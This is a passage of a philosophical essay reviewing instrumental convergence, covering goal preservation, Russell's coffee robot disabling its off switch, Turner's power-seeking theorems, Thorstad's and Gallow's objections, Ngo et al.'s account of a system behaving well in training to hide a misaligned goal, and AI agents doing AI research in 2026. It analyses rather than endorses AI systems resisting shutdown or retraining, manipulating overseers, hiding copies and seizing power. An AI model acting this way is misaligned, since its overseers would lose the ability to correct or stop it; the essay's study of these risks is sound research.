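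The best reply concerns the moment when Marian decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she presses, so she is declining to take a necessary means to a goal she has at that moment. Southan and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that abandoning a goal can't make an agent fail to achieve it while the agent still has it, because the failure comes later, when the agent no longer has the goal.

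But people can be irrational before they fail. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rationality, instrumental* (2012) describes people as instrumentally irrational when they fail to take necessary and effective means to their ends. Someone who decides to give up smoking and then fills the house with cigarettes is acting irrationally even before lighting one. Marian's decision looks like the same mistake.

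How an AI system scores the future matters more for predicting what it will do than whether dropping a goal counts as irrational. Suppose an agent with the goal of making paperclips makes 10 a day. Today it can keep that goal or switch to a goal of baking cakes. Tomorrow it will make 10 more paperclips if it keeps the goal and 50 cakes if it switches. Each paperclip is worth one point under the paperclip goal, and each cake is worth one point under the cake goal.

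| What the agent counts | Score if it keeps the goal | Score if it switches | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's results only | 10 | 10 | Either |
| Both days, by today's goal | 20 | 10 | Keep |
| Each day, by that day's goal | 20 | 60 | Switch |

An agent that judges present and future states by its current goal maximises the expected sum of V₀(sₜ), where sₜ is the state of the world at time t and V₀ is the agent's current measure of value. An agent that instead maximises the expected sum of Vₜ(sₜ), where Vₜ is the measure it will have at time t, would like to rewrite its goal at once into something very easy to achieve. Participants in the LessWrong discussion made both points, and one cited a paper by Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter, who found that an agent resists changes to its goal if it evaluates the future by its current goal.

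This seems to settle most of the practical question, since a goal-directed system that plans ahead will normally avoid losing its goal. Southan replies that the paper is not a prediction of what agents will do, and he accepts that it is plausible that AI systems will have preferences that favour their own continuation. He argues that this conclusion needs assumptions about how the systems value the future, which a thesis about all possible superintelligences can't take for granted. He is right, and it is still an open question whether training produces systems that plan in the required way.

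Sometimes an agent would do better to change its goal. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to push the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pushing the left button changes the agent's goal to pushing the right one, and pushing the right button changes it back. Pushing left serves the agent's present goal, so it has no reason to avoid the change. More realistically, a system might alter its goal to satisfy developers who would otherwise switch it off.

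The argument for goal preservation also doesn't cover parts of a goal that make no difference to what the agent does. Suppose an agent's goal is to make paperclips without killing anyone, and killing would never help it make more. If it dropped the ban on killing, it could expect to make just as many paperclips and still kill nobody. The argument gives it no reason to keep the ban, although its developers would badly want it to in case circumstances changed.

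In the published version of *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that instrumental rationality would bias an agent with randomly selected desires towards preserving those desires, as Bostrom conjectured.

### AI systems doing AI research in 2026

In 2026, AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better ones. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so part of the rise may come from choosing tasks better.

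EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated its agents' success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' judgement. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

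Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but it had no controlled experiment to confirm this.

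These are substantial results about capability, and they make Good's premise that machines can help design better machines much less speculative than it was in 1965. They are not evidence of Omohundro's drive, since the agents work on AI because developers assign them that work. An agent that repairs a training run on request might repair a payroll system just as readily. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text OpenAI's agents produced.

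Researchers could test for an instrumental drive toward self-improvement by giving an agent an unrelated task, such as sorting a large set of medical records, and the ability to alter its own code. If the agent improved itself without instructions when that would speed up the sorting, but left its code alone when it wouldn't, an instrumental drive would be the natural explanation. If it improved itself in both cases, it might have an intrinsic drive, or it might be repeating a habit from the AI research in its training data.

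The phrase "recursive self-improvement" blurs this difference. Linch applies it to any process in which current AI speeds up the training of future models, and considers it well under way. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that delegating tasks is far from automating the whole process, and notes that the highest level of automation in Anthropic's chart is still at 0%. Both can be right about the facts, since AI can greatly accelerate AI research while people choose every goal. OpenAI partly separates the terms. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but says it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

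The practice still matters for the theory because it gives AI systems an opportunity to act on such a drive. Omohundro's locked-out system had to break into its own code or trick an operator, whereas an agent that writes training code for the next model already has legitimate access to that code. Fourie argues that an end people impose on an AI system can make certain enabling conditions necessary, just as an end of its own would. An agent assigned to train a better model could therefore have an instrumental reason to obtain more compute, even if it has no interest in improving itself.

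Goal preservation also gives agents a reason to do such work badly, or to steer it. A system that strongly protected its goals would be reluctant to help train a replacement with different ones, unless it could pass on its own. In AI 2027, Agent-4 tries to do this when it designs Agent-5. OpenAI's success rates show no obvious sign of such reluctance. But an agent may help because it doesn't connect the code it is fixing with its own replacement, and some models have appeared to resist retraining in experiments that made the connection explicit.

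## Power and resistance to shutdown

Most of the proposed drives are ways of gaining or keeping power. Money, processors, information and better reasoning all let a system bring about more outcomes, and a system that is off can't do anything. Tarsney notes that Omohundro and Bostrom seldom used the concept of power explicitly. Later researchers, including the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), made it central.

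Goal preservation fits this category less neatly. Changing a robot's goal leaves its abilities intact, but judged by the old goal, the change is like handing all those abilities to someone else.

The argument so far sounds more alarming than it is because, in ordinary speech, power often means power over other people. A chess program that gets a faster processor gains power in the argument's informal sense without anyone else losing any. Getting from there to a conflict with humans takes a further step, concerning the off switch.

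### The coffee robot

The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrated this step in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) with a robot whose job is to fetch coffee. The robot does not fear death or value its own survival, but it still has a reason to avoid being shut down because, in the phrase that Tarsney credits to Russell, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Suppose the robot will succeed 95% of the time if it stays on, but there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Its overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%. Disabling the switch would raise this to 95%. If that takes no time and nobody reacts, a robot whose only goal is to deliver the coffee will do it.

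Small changes to the story remove the robot's incentive to resist shutdown. If the owner would switch the robot off only to send a faster one, shutdown doesn't make the coffee less likely to arrive. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no reason to stay on. If tampering with the switch carried a 15% chance that the owner would notice and remove the battery, the robot's chance of success if it tampered would fall to about 81%, so it would do better to leave the switch alone.

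*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) generalises the argument. As long as people can stop a system or revoke its goal, there is some chance that they will, which lowers how much of its goal the system can expect to achieve. The expected loss is the chance of an override multiplied by how much an override would reduce the system's achievement of its goal. For the coffee robot, this is 0.10 × 0.95, or 9.5 percentage points. Under this argument, a system comes into conflict with its overseers in particular because they are the people who can impose this loss.

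A benevolent goal doesn't necessarily remove the conflict. A system that wants people to flourish has no reason to kill them, but Clark argues that it may still have a reason to prevent them from ever using the override. It could do this without hurting anyone, by making itself indispensable or influencing what its overseers think. It could also do what people want, since they rarely switch off a system that does.

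Clark's argument applies only to systems that regard their goal as settled and don't expect an override to correct any mistakes. Suppose the coffee robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its owner wants coffee (worth 1) and a 40% chance that the owner's doctor has forbidden it (worth −1). If the robot disables the switch and delivers the coffee, the expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it leaves the switch alone, and the owner stops it exactly when the coffee is unwelcome, the expected value is 0.6, so the robot prefers that its owner keep the switch. It would lose that preference if it became certain whether the coffee was welcome, or if it thought the owner pressed the switch at random.

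### A formal definition of power

The coffee robot has one particular goal, whereas instrumental convergence is a claim about a wide range of goals. The best-known attempt to prove such a claim is by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which has these parts:

- a finite set of states, each a complete description of the agent's situation;
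- a set of actions;
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, based only on the current state and the action the agent takes.

A reward function R assigns a number to each state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.5, a reward one step later counts half as much. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible total of discounted rewards. V*(s, γ) is that total when the agent starts from state s.

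Turner and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the reward function. They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent would do from there, on average, across many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent doesn't control where it starts. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

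Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2, so the state's power is 1/2. An agent that can move to any of three states and stay there will choose the one with the highest reward, which averages 3/4. With n states to choose from, the power is n/(n + 1).

This definition matches the idea that power is the ability to achieve many different goals, but it assumes an agent that always finds the best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would lead you to choose a winning lottery ticket, though it would be odd to say you have the power to win the lottery. They offer a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows, so an agent gains power by learning about its environment. Neither version refers to power over other people.

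Power in this sense also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an informal account of the theory, Alexander Turner imagines two roommates who agree that one will choose today's ice cream shop and the other will choose where they live next year. The first has more power in the short term, and the second has more in the long term.

### What "most reward functions" means

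The power of a state depends on which reward functions go into the average. If they all rewarded only being off, the off state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that didn't depend on a particular choice of reward functions, so they compared each reward function with its permutations, which assign the same rewards to different states. They say a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the claim as favour its opposite.

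For example, suppose an agent can either shut down, which puts it in the state Off for good, or stay on and then choose between three final states, A, B and C. The agent is rewarded only for its final state. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four states.

| State with the highest reward | Number of assignments | Best first action |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 6 | Shut down |
| A | 6 | Stay on |
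| B | 6 | Stay on |
| C | 6 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in 18 of the 24 assignments, or 75%. Any four different numbers would give the same result, because all that matters is which state gets the largest. With n final states available to an agent that stays on, the fraction is n/(n + 1), which is 99% for 99 states. (This happens to be the same formula as for power above. There it gives the average reward of the agent's best option, and here it gives how often the agent must stay on to reach its best option.)

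The proof starts with any assignment in which Off has the highest reward and swaps that reward with A's, B's or C's. Each swap produces an assignment in which staying on is best, and no two starting assignments lead to the same result. So for every assignment that favours shutdown, three favour staying on.

The main theorem of Turner and colleagues applies the same idea to larger environments, for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. That average depends only on where the agent ends up, which may be a single state or a cycle of states that it repeats forever. Suppose that one set of these long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, meaning that swapping some states would turn the smaller set into part of the larger one. Suppose also that neither set shares any states with the other outcomes that could be optimal. Then for most reward functions, an optimal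 agent is at least as likely to end up in the larger set as in the smaller one.

Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can never leave. A corollary of the theorem implies that if the agent can reach other states and stay in them, it will avoid shutdown under most reward functions. Turner and colleagues give the example of the video game Pac-Man, where touching a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive gives access to thousands of other long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though most are unrelated to the game's usual score.

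A short-sighted agent may have no such tendency. In the small example, an agent that stays on moves first to a state where it has yet to choose between A, B and C. If it cares only about its next reward, it compares that state with Off, and each has the higher reward in half of the possible assignments. Turner and colleagues have a result that holds for every discount rate, but it requires one action's options to contain an exact copy of the other's, a condition that is hard to satisfy in practice.

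The action that gives more power isn't always the best one for most goals. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one action leads to a state with access to three final states, and another leads to a state with access to two of those three. The first action gives more power (3/4 against 2/3). But if rewards are independent and uniformly random, the second is optimal with probability 2/3, because for most goals the more powerful state is a detour.

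"Most" here means most of the possible reward assignments. The 18 in 24 would be a 75% chance only if every assignment were equally likely, and AI developers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and they say their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They conjecture from the theorem, but don't prove, that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

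### From optimal agents to trained ones

Real AI systems rarely find an optimal policy, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the result doesn't require one. They consider any decision procedure with adjustable settings, such as the reward function developers use in training. Roughly, the procedure is retargetable away from shutdown if, whenever its settings make it choose shutdown, rearranging them would make it choose something else. If n different rearrangements always do this, and never turn two different settings into the same one, then at least n times as many settings favour staying on as favour shutdown.

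Agents that maximise reward are retargetable, as are agents that learn by trial and error which action yields the most reward, but an agent that does the same thing whatever its settings is not.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects items from a series of rooms. DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, couldn't train an agent to leave the first room, so no change of reward could have made its agents leave. A better algorithm might train an agent that stays there because a key in the first room gives a higher reward than a sword further on. Swapping the two rewards would then produce an agent that goes for the sword.

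Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable, because a method is more useful if it can train agents for many tasks. They infer that sufficiently advanced agents will seek power under most settings. The expectation is plausible, but the inference still relies on counting every setting equally, and a method that could train an agent to do almost anything could presumably also train it to accept shutdown.

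Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, account for the effect of training by considering all the goals that are consistent with how an agent behaved in training. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent could have learned either to reach the coin or to reach the end. When researchers placed the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

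Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns one of these training-compatible goals at random. It then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or continue, and can reach only states it never visited in training. The agent's training behaviour doesn't constrain how its goal ranks those states, so every permutation of their rewards is still compatible with training, and the counting argument applies again. If n of these states are ones the agent can revisit often enough to outweigh the single reward from shutdown, n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, or 90% with nine such states.

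This result depends mostly on the assumption that the goal is chosen at random. Training-compatible goals can rank unfamiliar states in any order, but real training tends to produce systems that treat new situations like the familiar ones they resemble. When the coin moved, the CoinRun agent did what it had always done rather than choosing at random. Similarly, an agent that had stopped on request thousands of times in training would probably be more likely to stop in a new situation than the formula implies. It might still not stop if the new situation differed in a way that mattered to its goal, and Krakovna and Kramar are right that good behaviour in training can't rule this out.

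### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad distinguishes three versions of the convergence claim in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, and argues that these theorems don't support the strongest one. That version holds that many intelligent agents would probably pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

Thorstad's most important objection is that we can't learn which reward functions training will produce by counting them. He imagines that he could help an old lady cross the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and that he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. As in the small example above, there are four outcomes and 24 ways to assign the values, and he would commit a crime in 18 of them. But his actual values aren't a matter of luck, and adding more crimes to the list would raise the fraction without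 making him any more dangerous.

This seems decisive against treating the count as a probability. Thorstad goes further and expects that a superintelligent system with imperfect training and an imperfect capacity for moral learning would still reliably conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. This prediction about training needs evidence as much as the opposite prediction does. A system could also reach the correct moral conclusion and not act on it, if Bostrom is right that intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal.

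Another of Thorstad's objections shows how much the theorems depend on how we divide up the possible outcomes. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states, the small example has 13 final states, and entering Dreamland is best for 10/13 (about 77%) of the possible rankings.

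The number of states open to an agent probably isn't a good guide to what it will do, so we can't infer that it will avoid shutdown just because shutdown is only one state. If the number did predict behaviour, developers could make AI systems safe by giving them enough sheep to count, since each sheep counted would add a state. It's more natural to think that an agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same.

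The coffee robot example, however, does not depend on counting states. The robot ranks every sheep-counting state equally low because the coffee is not delivered in any of them. Dreamland is therefore a serious problem for the theorems but not for Russell's argument, which requires only that the system's goal depend on things it can achieve while it is running, as is true of most useful tasks.

Thorstad also argues that keeping options open falls far short of disempowering humanity. An agent that stays on to save whales is seeking power as Turner and colleagues define it. Disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with, a point Thorstad takes from Gallow. And an agent can value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe, as most people do.

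He adds that shutdown avoidance bears mainly on a later stage of the argument for catastrophe. If a system were already trying to disempower humanity, its resistance to shutdown would help explain why people couldn't turn it off, but not why it was trying to disempower them. A defender could answer that resisting shutdown might itself lead to a struggle for control if overseers kept finding new ways to stop the system. But this answer requires that smaller measures, such as hiding a copy of itself, wouldn't be enough and that the system expects to win, and the theorems establish neither condition.

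In an earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objected that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. He argued that the theorems show, at most, that designers should apply some judgement.

### Replies, and Turner's own doubts

Some defenders of the argument don't rely on counting. Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that power helps a system pursue whatever problematic objective it has. He concedes that it may not be very hard to train systems not to seek power in unintended ways if developers actively try, whereas human evolution involved no such effort. The dispute is therefore largely about how well training works.

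*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), by Richard Ngo and colleagues, gives a reason to think that training could strengthen a misaligned goal. Suppose a system has already developed such a goal, and the goal is broad in scope. If the system expects its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, it will behave well during training to avoid the penalty. Its good behaviour earns high reward, so training reinforces the goal that led to it. Once the system recognises that training is over, it may seek power more openly.

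This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that high reward in training shows that a system has the right goals. It answers Thorstad less well, because it starts with a system that already has a misaligned goal and plans around its own training, whereas he asks how likely training is to produce such a system.

Clark replies to a related objection from Gallow by arguing that the loss from an override follows from having a settled goal, so nobody has to specify how likely different goals are. Clark concedes that this establishes only the direction of the incentive, not its size, so it isn't a prediction of what a system will do.

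Turner has sharply criticized how people use his theorems. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objects mainly to its very unrealistic picture of what reward does. In the theorems, the reward function is the agent's goal, whereas in actual reinforcement learning, reward only guides training and the resulting system need not care about it at all. Turner considers the later work on retargetability more realistic in this respect.

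He has also rejected a broader family of counting arguments in an essay called *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. He disputes the argument that training will probably produce systems that deceive their developers because more of the possible goals would lead a system to deceive than not. Addition illustrates the problem with this reasoning. There are 100 ways to add two digits from 0 to 9, with 19 possible answers. If a network learns 90 of the sums, there are 19¹⁰, or about 6 trillion, ways to fill in the other ten, and only one is entirely correct. Counting would suggest that the network has almost no chance of learning to add, yet trained networks often generalise correctly to sums they haven't seen.

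A commenter on the essay replied that the people best known for counting arguments don't endorse counting functions in this way. They could instead count the network weight settings that produce each kind of behaviour, which would be more relevant to what training finds, but nobody knows how to do that for a large model.

Turner mainly doubts that systems would come to seek power without anyone training or instructing them to pursue large goals. He still worries about people who deliberately turn models into autonomous agents and give them large-scale projects. Such an agent can't finish its task while it is off, so Russell's argument applies to it whether or not the theorems do.

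## Whether AI systems would act on these incentives

The coffee robot disables its off switch because it has one goal and loses nothing by doing so. A forecast that real AI systems would take control from humanity depends on several more steps in the argument, and critics have objected to most of them.

Carlsmith sets out the steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He considers whether all of the following will be true by 2070:

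1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, military strategy or persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could do with power over people.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways, whatever inputs they meet in use, than to build systems that sometimes do but still look attractive to deploy.
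4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways on a large scale, causing, say, over $1 trillion of damage between them.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. His overall estimate was about 5% in April 2021, and he had raised it to more than 10% by May 2022. If six premises each have a 61% probability on this basis, the probability that all six are true is about 5%, so someone can think each premise is more likely than not and still think the catastrophe is unlikely.

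Instrumental convergence supports premises 3 and 4. If power helps planning agents pursue almost any objective, as Carlsmith argues, many different mistakes in a system's objectives would lead it to seek power, and developers would struggle to find useful objectives that didn't. Someone who halved the probability of each premise would cut the overall probability to a quarter of its original value.

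Carlsmith thinks a power-seeking AI system would be unlike other dangerous technologies because it would work against the people trying to contain it. Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up, but it doesn't counteract cleanup efforts.

### Whether advanced AI would have goals

The argument covers only systems that plan in pursuit of objectives. According to an older line of thought, any sufficiently advanced AI would become such a system, whatever its builders intended, because anything else would be wasteful. This view relies on coherence arguments, which AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) summarises as follows: an entity whose preferences violate the axioms of expected utility theory is liable to lose things it values.

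Suppose an agent prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap for a fruit it prefers. It starts with a plum and pays to swap it for a pear, then for an apple, then for a plum. It now has the fruit it started with and is three pence poorer. An agent that gave each outcome a consistent score and maximised its expected score would never make this mistake.

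Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* disputes the inference from coherence to goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his argument that maximising a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed, because any behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a function that assigns the highest value to exactly that series of twitches and zero to everything else, but there is no reason to worry that it will take over a data centre. *Against Instrumental Convergence* similarly argues that most possible minds are not utility maximisers in the usual sense.

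Shah is right about the mathematics, but Grace (2021) replied in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that behaviour isn't coherent just because an observer can find a utility function that fits it. Coherence arguments are about how a system's behaviour relates to its own preferences. We could describe the fruit trader as an agent that loves swapping, but if it wants to keep its money, it is still losing something it values.

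Grace identifies three main ways this could change real AI systems. A system could notice its losses and reform its own preferences. The process that produces the system, whether deliberate design or selection for success, could favour more coherent versions. Coherent systems could also have an advantage in competition with incoherent ones. But the twitching robot doesn't want anything, so it has no losses to notice, and the fruit trader may go on as before if nobody offers it a bad series of trades.

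AI Impacts concludes that systems that are already slightly goal-directed face some pressure towards coherence, and arguably towards goal-directedness, but need not become coherent. Nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Tarsney assumes in his proofs that agents maximise expected utility, but he is sceptical of the argument that optimisation will eliminate all agents that don't.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a better argument, which doesn't depend on coherence, that a superintelligence would very likely behave in a goal-oriented way. AI companies want such behaviour because it is useful, and solving problems over a long period is much the same as pursuing a goal. An agent that spends two days tracing a bug has to notice when an approach isn't working, find another and keep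 its goal in mind.

This makes it hard to believe that companies will build very capable agents with no goals at all, but it leaves open how far those goals will extend. An agent can work relentlessly on a bug for two days and have no preference about what happens afterward. Most AI takeover scenarios require a system that cares about the world well beyond its current task, and usefulness to customers is a weaker reason to expect that than to expect agents with some goals.

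### From useful to catastrophic

Even if advanced AI systems have lasting goals, they might not pursue power to a dangerous degree. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad distinguishes three versions of the convergence claim. The table lists them, with examples from his own attitudes to money and power.

| Claim | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations | Money would help with many of his goals |
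| Goal Pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things | He hopes his employer pays him every month |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | They would pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded | He would have to seek total control over everyone, which most people find unappealing |

Bostrom infers Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization, but an agent also has to consider the downsides of the pursuit. Gallow observes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, yet he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take. He argues that a downside is whatever the agent doesn't want, so anyone who replies that the downsides would be small for a superintelligence, because it could get rich with much less effort, is assuming something about its desires.

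Carlsmith's conclusion requires Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that AI systems would pursue their goals even if doing so permanently disempowered humanity. An agent can want something without being willing to harm others to get it. Thorstad, for example, wants money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. A power-seeking AI system would need to care so little about people that it accepted that outcome.

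Thorstad therefore argues that slight misalignment isn't enough. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but wouldn't endanger anyone. He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be serious enough. In "catastrophic underweighting", the system gives far too little weight to some kinds of human disempowerment. In "rapid swamping", the system gives disempowerment weight but values something else so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm.

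Rapid swamping is the more worrying of these because it could go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose a system gives itself one point for each theorem it proves and deducts a million points for disempowering humanity. It won't take control if doing so would let it prove 100,000 more theorems, but it will once it is capable enough to expect 10 million more. Its values haven't changed, and its developers may have seen only good behaviour until then. Capping the points it could earn from theorems would solve the problem, as would an aversion to disempowering people that no number of theorems could outweigh.

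Training might produce such a system by rewarding the wrong thing. In one experiment, an agent that earned reward for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head. Russell imagines a superintelligence that is asked to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every living person tumours so that it can run more trials. A system can also learn the wrong goal from correct rewards. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, but it came to collect keys as well, and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

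Thorstad replies that many of these failures come from very simple systems, and that none comes close to the misalignment a catastrophe would require. Language models understand a great deal about morality and about what people mean by their instructions. As an illustration, he told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours, it refused on moral grounds.

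GPT-4o was describing what it would do in an imaginary situation where it gained nothing by saying yes. A badly misaligned system would have good reason to give the same answer, and Thorstad acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that such a system would hardly reveal its plans. This limitation matters more than the model's age. GPT-4o is old, and Thorstad calls it far from the best, but a current model would almost certainly give the same answer.

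The conversation is evidence against the old fear that a superintelligence would take an instruction like "cure cancer" literally because it couldn't work out what we meant. It is much weaker evidence against the fear that a system would understand what we meant but have different goals.

Bensinger and colleagues hold that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals and that building one that does would be lethally dangerous. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) disputes a related argument in a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He argues that AI systems with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. A system might care about something very strange and yet never meet a situation in which it would rather take control than follow instructions.

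Carlsmith seems right that a system's values don't have to be correct in every imaginable situation. But one situation that matters is a real opportunity to take over, and developers can't safely test how a system responds to one. They can stage a fake opportunity, but a capable system might recognise it as fake. They can also infer what the system would do from how it behaves when less is at stake, but that inference would fail in the theorem example.

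### Randomly chosen desires

Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that an AI system's desires are a random sample from all possible desires, which ought to be the ideal case for instrumental convergence. He then uses decision theory to work out what a perfectly rational agent with such desires would tend to do.

In his model, a world is a complete history of everything that happens. Each world gets a random number for how much the agent likes it, drawn independently of the numbers for other worlds. The agent then chooses the plan with the highest expected value.

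If the agent compares any two plans, it is equally likely to prefer either one. This holds even if the agent gathers vast resources in one plan and spends its life dancing the Macarena in the other. But some kinds of choices become more likely when the agent has several plans to choose from or will make further choices later. Gallow finds three such biases:

- The agent favours plans that leave less to chance. A plan that could lead to any of four worlds, each equally likely, has the average of four random numbers as its value. This average varies only half as much as a single number, so the plan is less often the best one available (and less often the worst).
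- The agent favours choices that leave it more choices later. Suppose it can take one of ten prizes, which it sees one per day, and taking a prize ends the game. It takes the first day's prize only if that is its favourite, so it waits 90% of the time.
- The agent favours keeping its desires. If it will choose between A and B tomorrow, and changing its desires would make it choose B, then keeping them is better if it now wants A and usually no worse if it now wants B.

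These biases can be small. In Gallow's example with three options that leave different amounts to chance, the agent chooses them about 38%, 33% and 29% of the time. He also stresses that a bias can make a choice more likely while leaving it unlikely overall.

Self-preservation is not among the biases, because the random numbers are no higher on average for worlds in which the agent is alive. Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to show that the bias towards having more choices later needn't promote survival either. The agent can stop playing, which is safe, or pull the trigger, which has a one-in-six chance of killing it. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. With up to nine rounds, there are ten plans (stop at once, stop after one round, and so on), and nine of them begin with pulling the trigger, so an agent that was equally likely to choose any plan would pull it at least once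 90% of the time.

Gallow's result challenges the view that we can predict a system will try to survive while knowing nothing about its goals. But a commenter on Gallow's draft made the good objection that we should ask how many of the best plans begin by improving the agent's position, instead of comparing pairs of complete plans.

For example, suppose a dial is at zero, and an agent can either move it one notch up or down, or first improve its tools and then move it ten notches up or down. Half of all agents want the dial as high as possible, and half want it as low as possible. Between any two of the four final positions (+1, −1, +10 and −10), half of the agents prefer one and half prefer the other, as Gallow says. Yet every agent improves its tools first, because its favourite position is either +10 or −10.

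In Gallow's model, by contrast, the four positions would get unrelated random values, and only half of the agents would improve their tools. So his result depends heavily on the assumption that how much an agent likes one world is unrelated to how much it likes a similar one. Several other commenters criticized this assumption, and it is hard to defend, because an agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will probably also like one with a million and one.

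When the commenter first posed a much larger version of this example, Gallow replied that he didn't know what the agent would do. More plans begin with the improvement, which makes the agent more likely to choose it, but those plans also leave more to chance, which has the opposite effect. The commenter answered that one could design the example so that neither bias applied, as in the dial version.

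The objection shows that instrumental convergence still holds for many goals with a simple structure, including most of the goals people worry about. But it depends on an assumption about what the agent wants, and Gallow's main point was that such assumptions are unavoidable. He thinks we need careful empirical work on what desires future AI systems are likely to have.

### When power is predictable

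Tarsney asks when we can say that one position gives an agent more power than another without knowing what the agent wants. He represents a position by the set of lotteries it makes available, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one position offers every lottery that a second does, plus others, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first also improves on the second in every direction, as having more money might by raising the chance of success at anything, any agent that cares about the outcome will choose it.

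This appears to contradict Gallow on self-preservation. A dead agent has only one lottery, whatever happens if it does nothing. A living agent can also do nothing, so Tarsney reasons that it has at least as many lotteries as a dead one and usually more.

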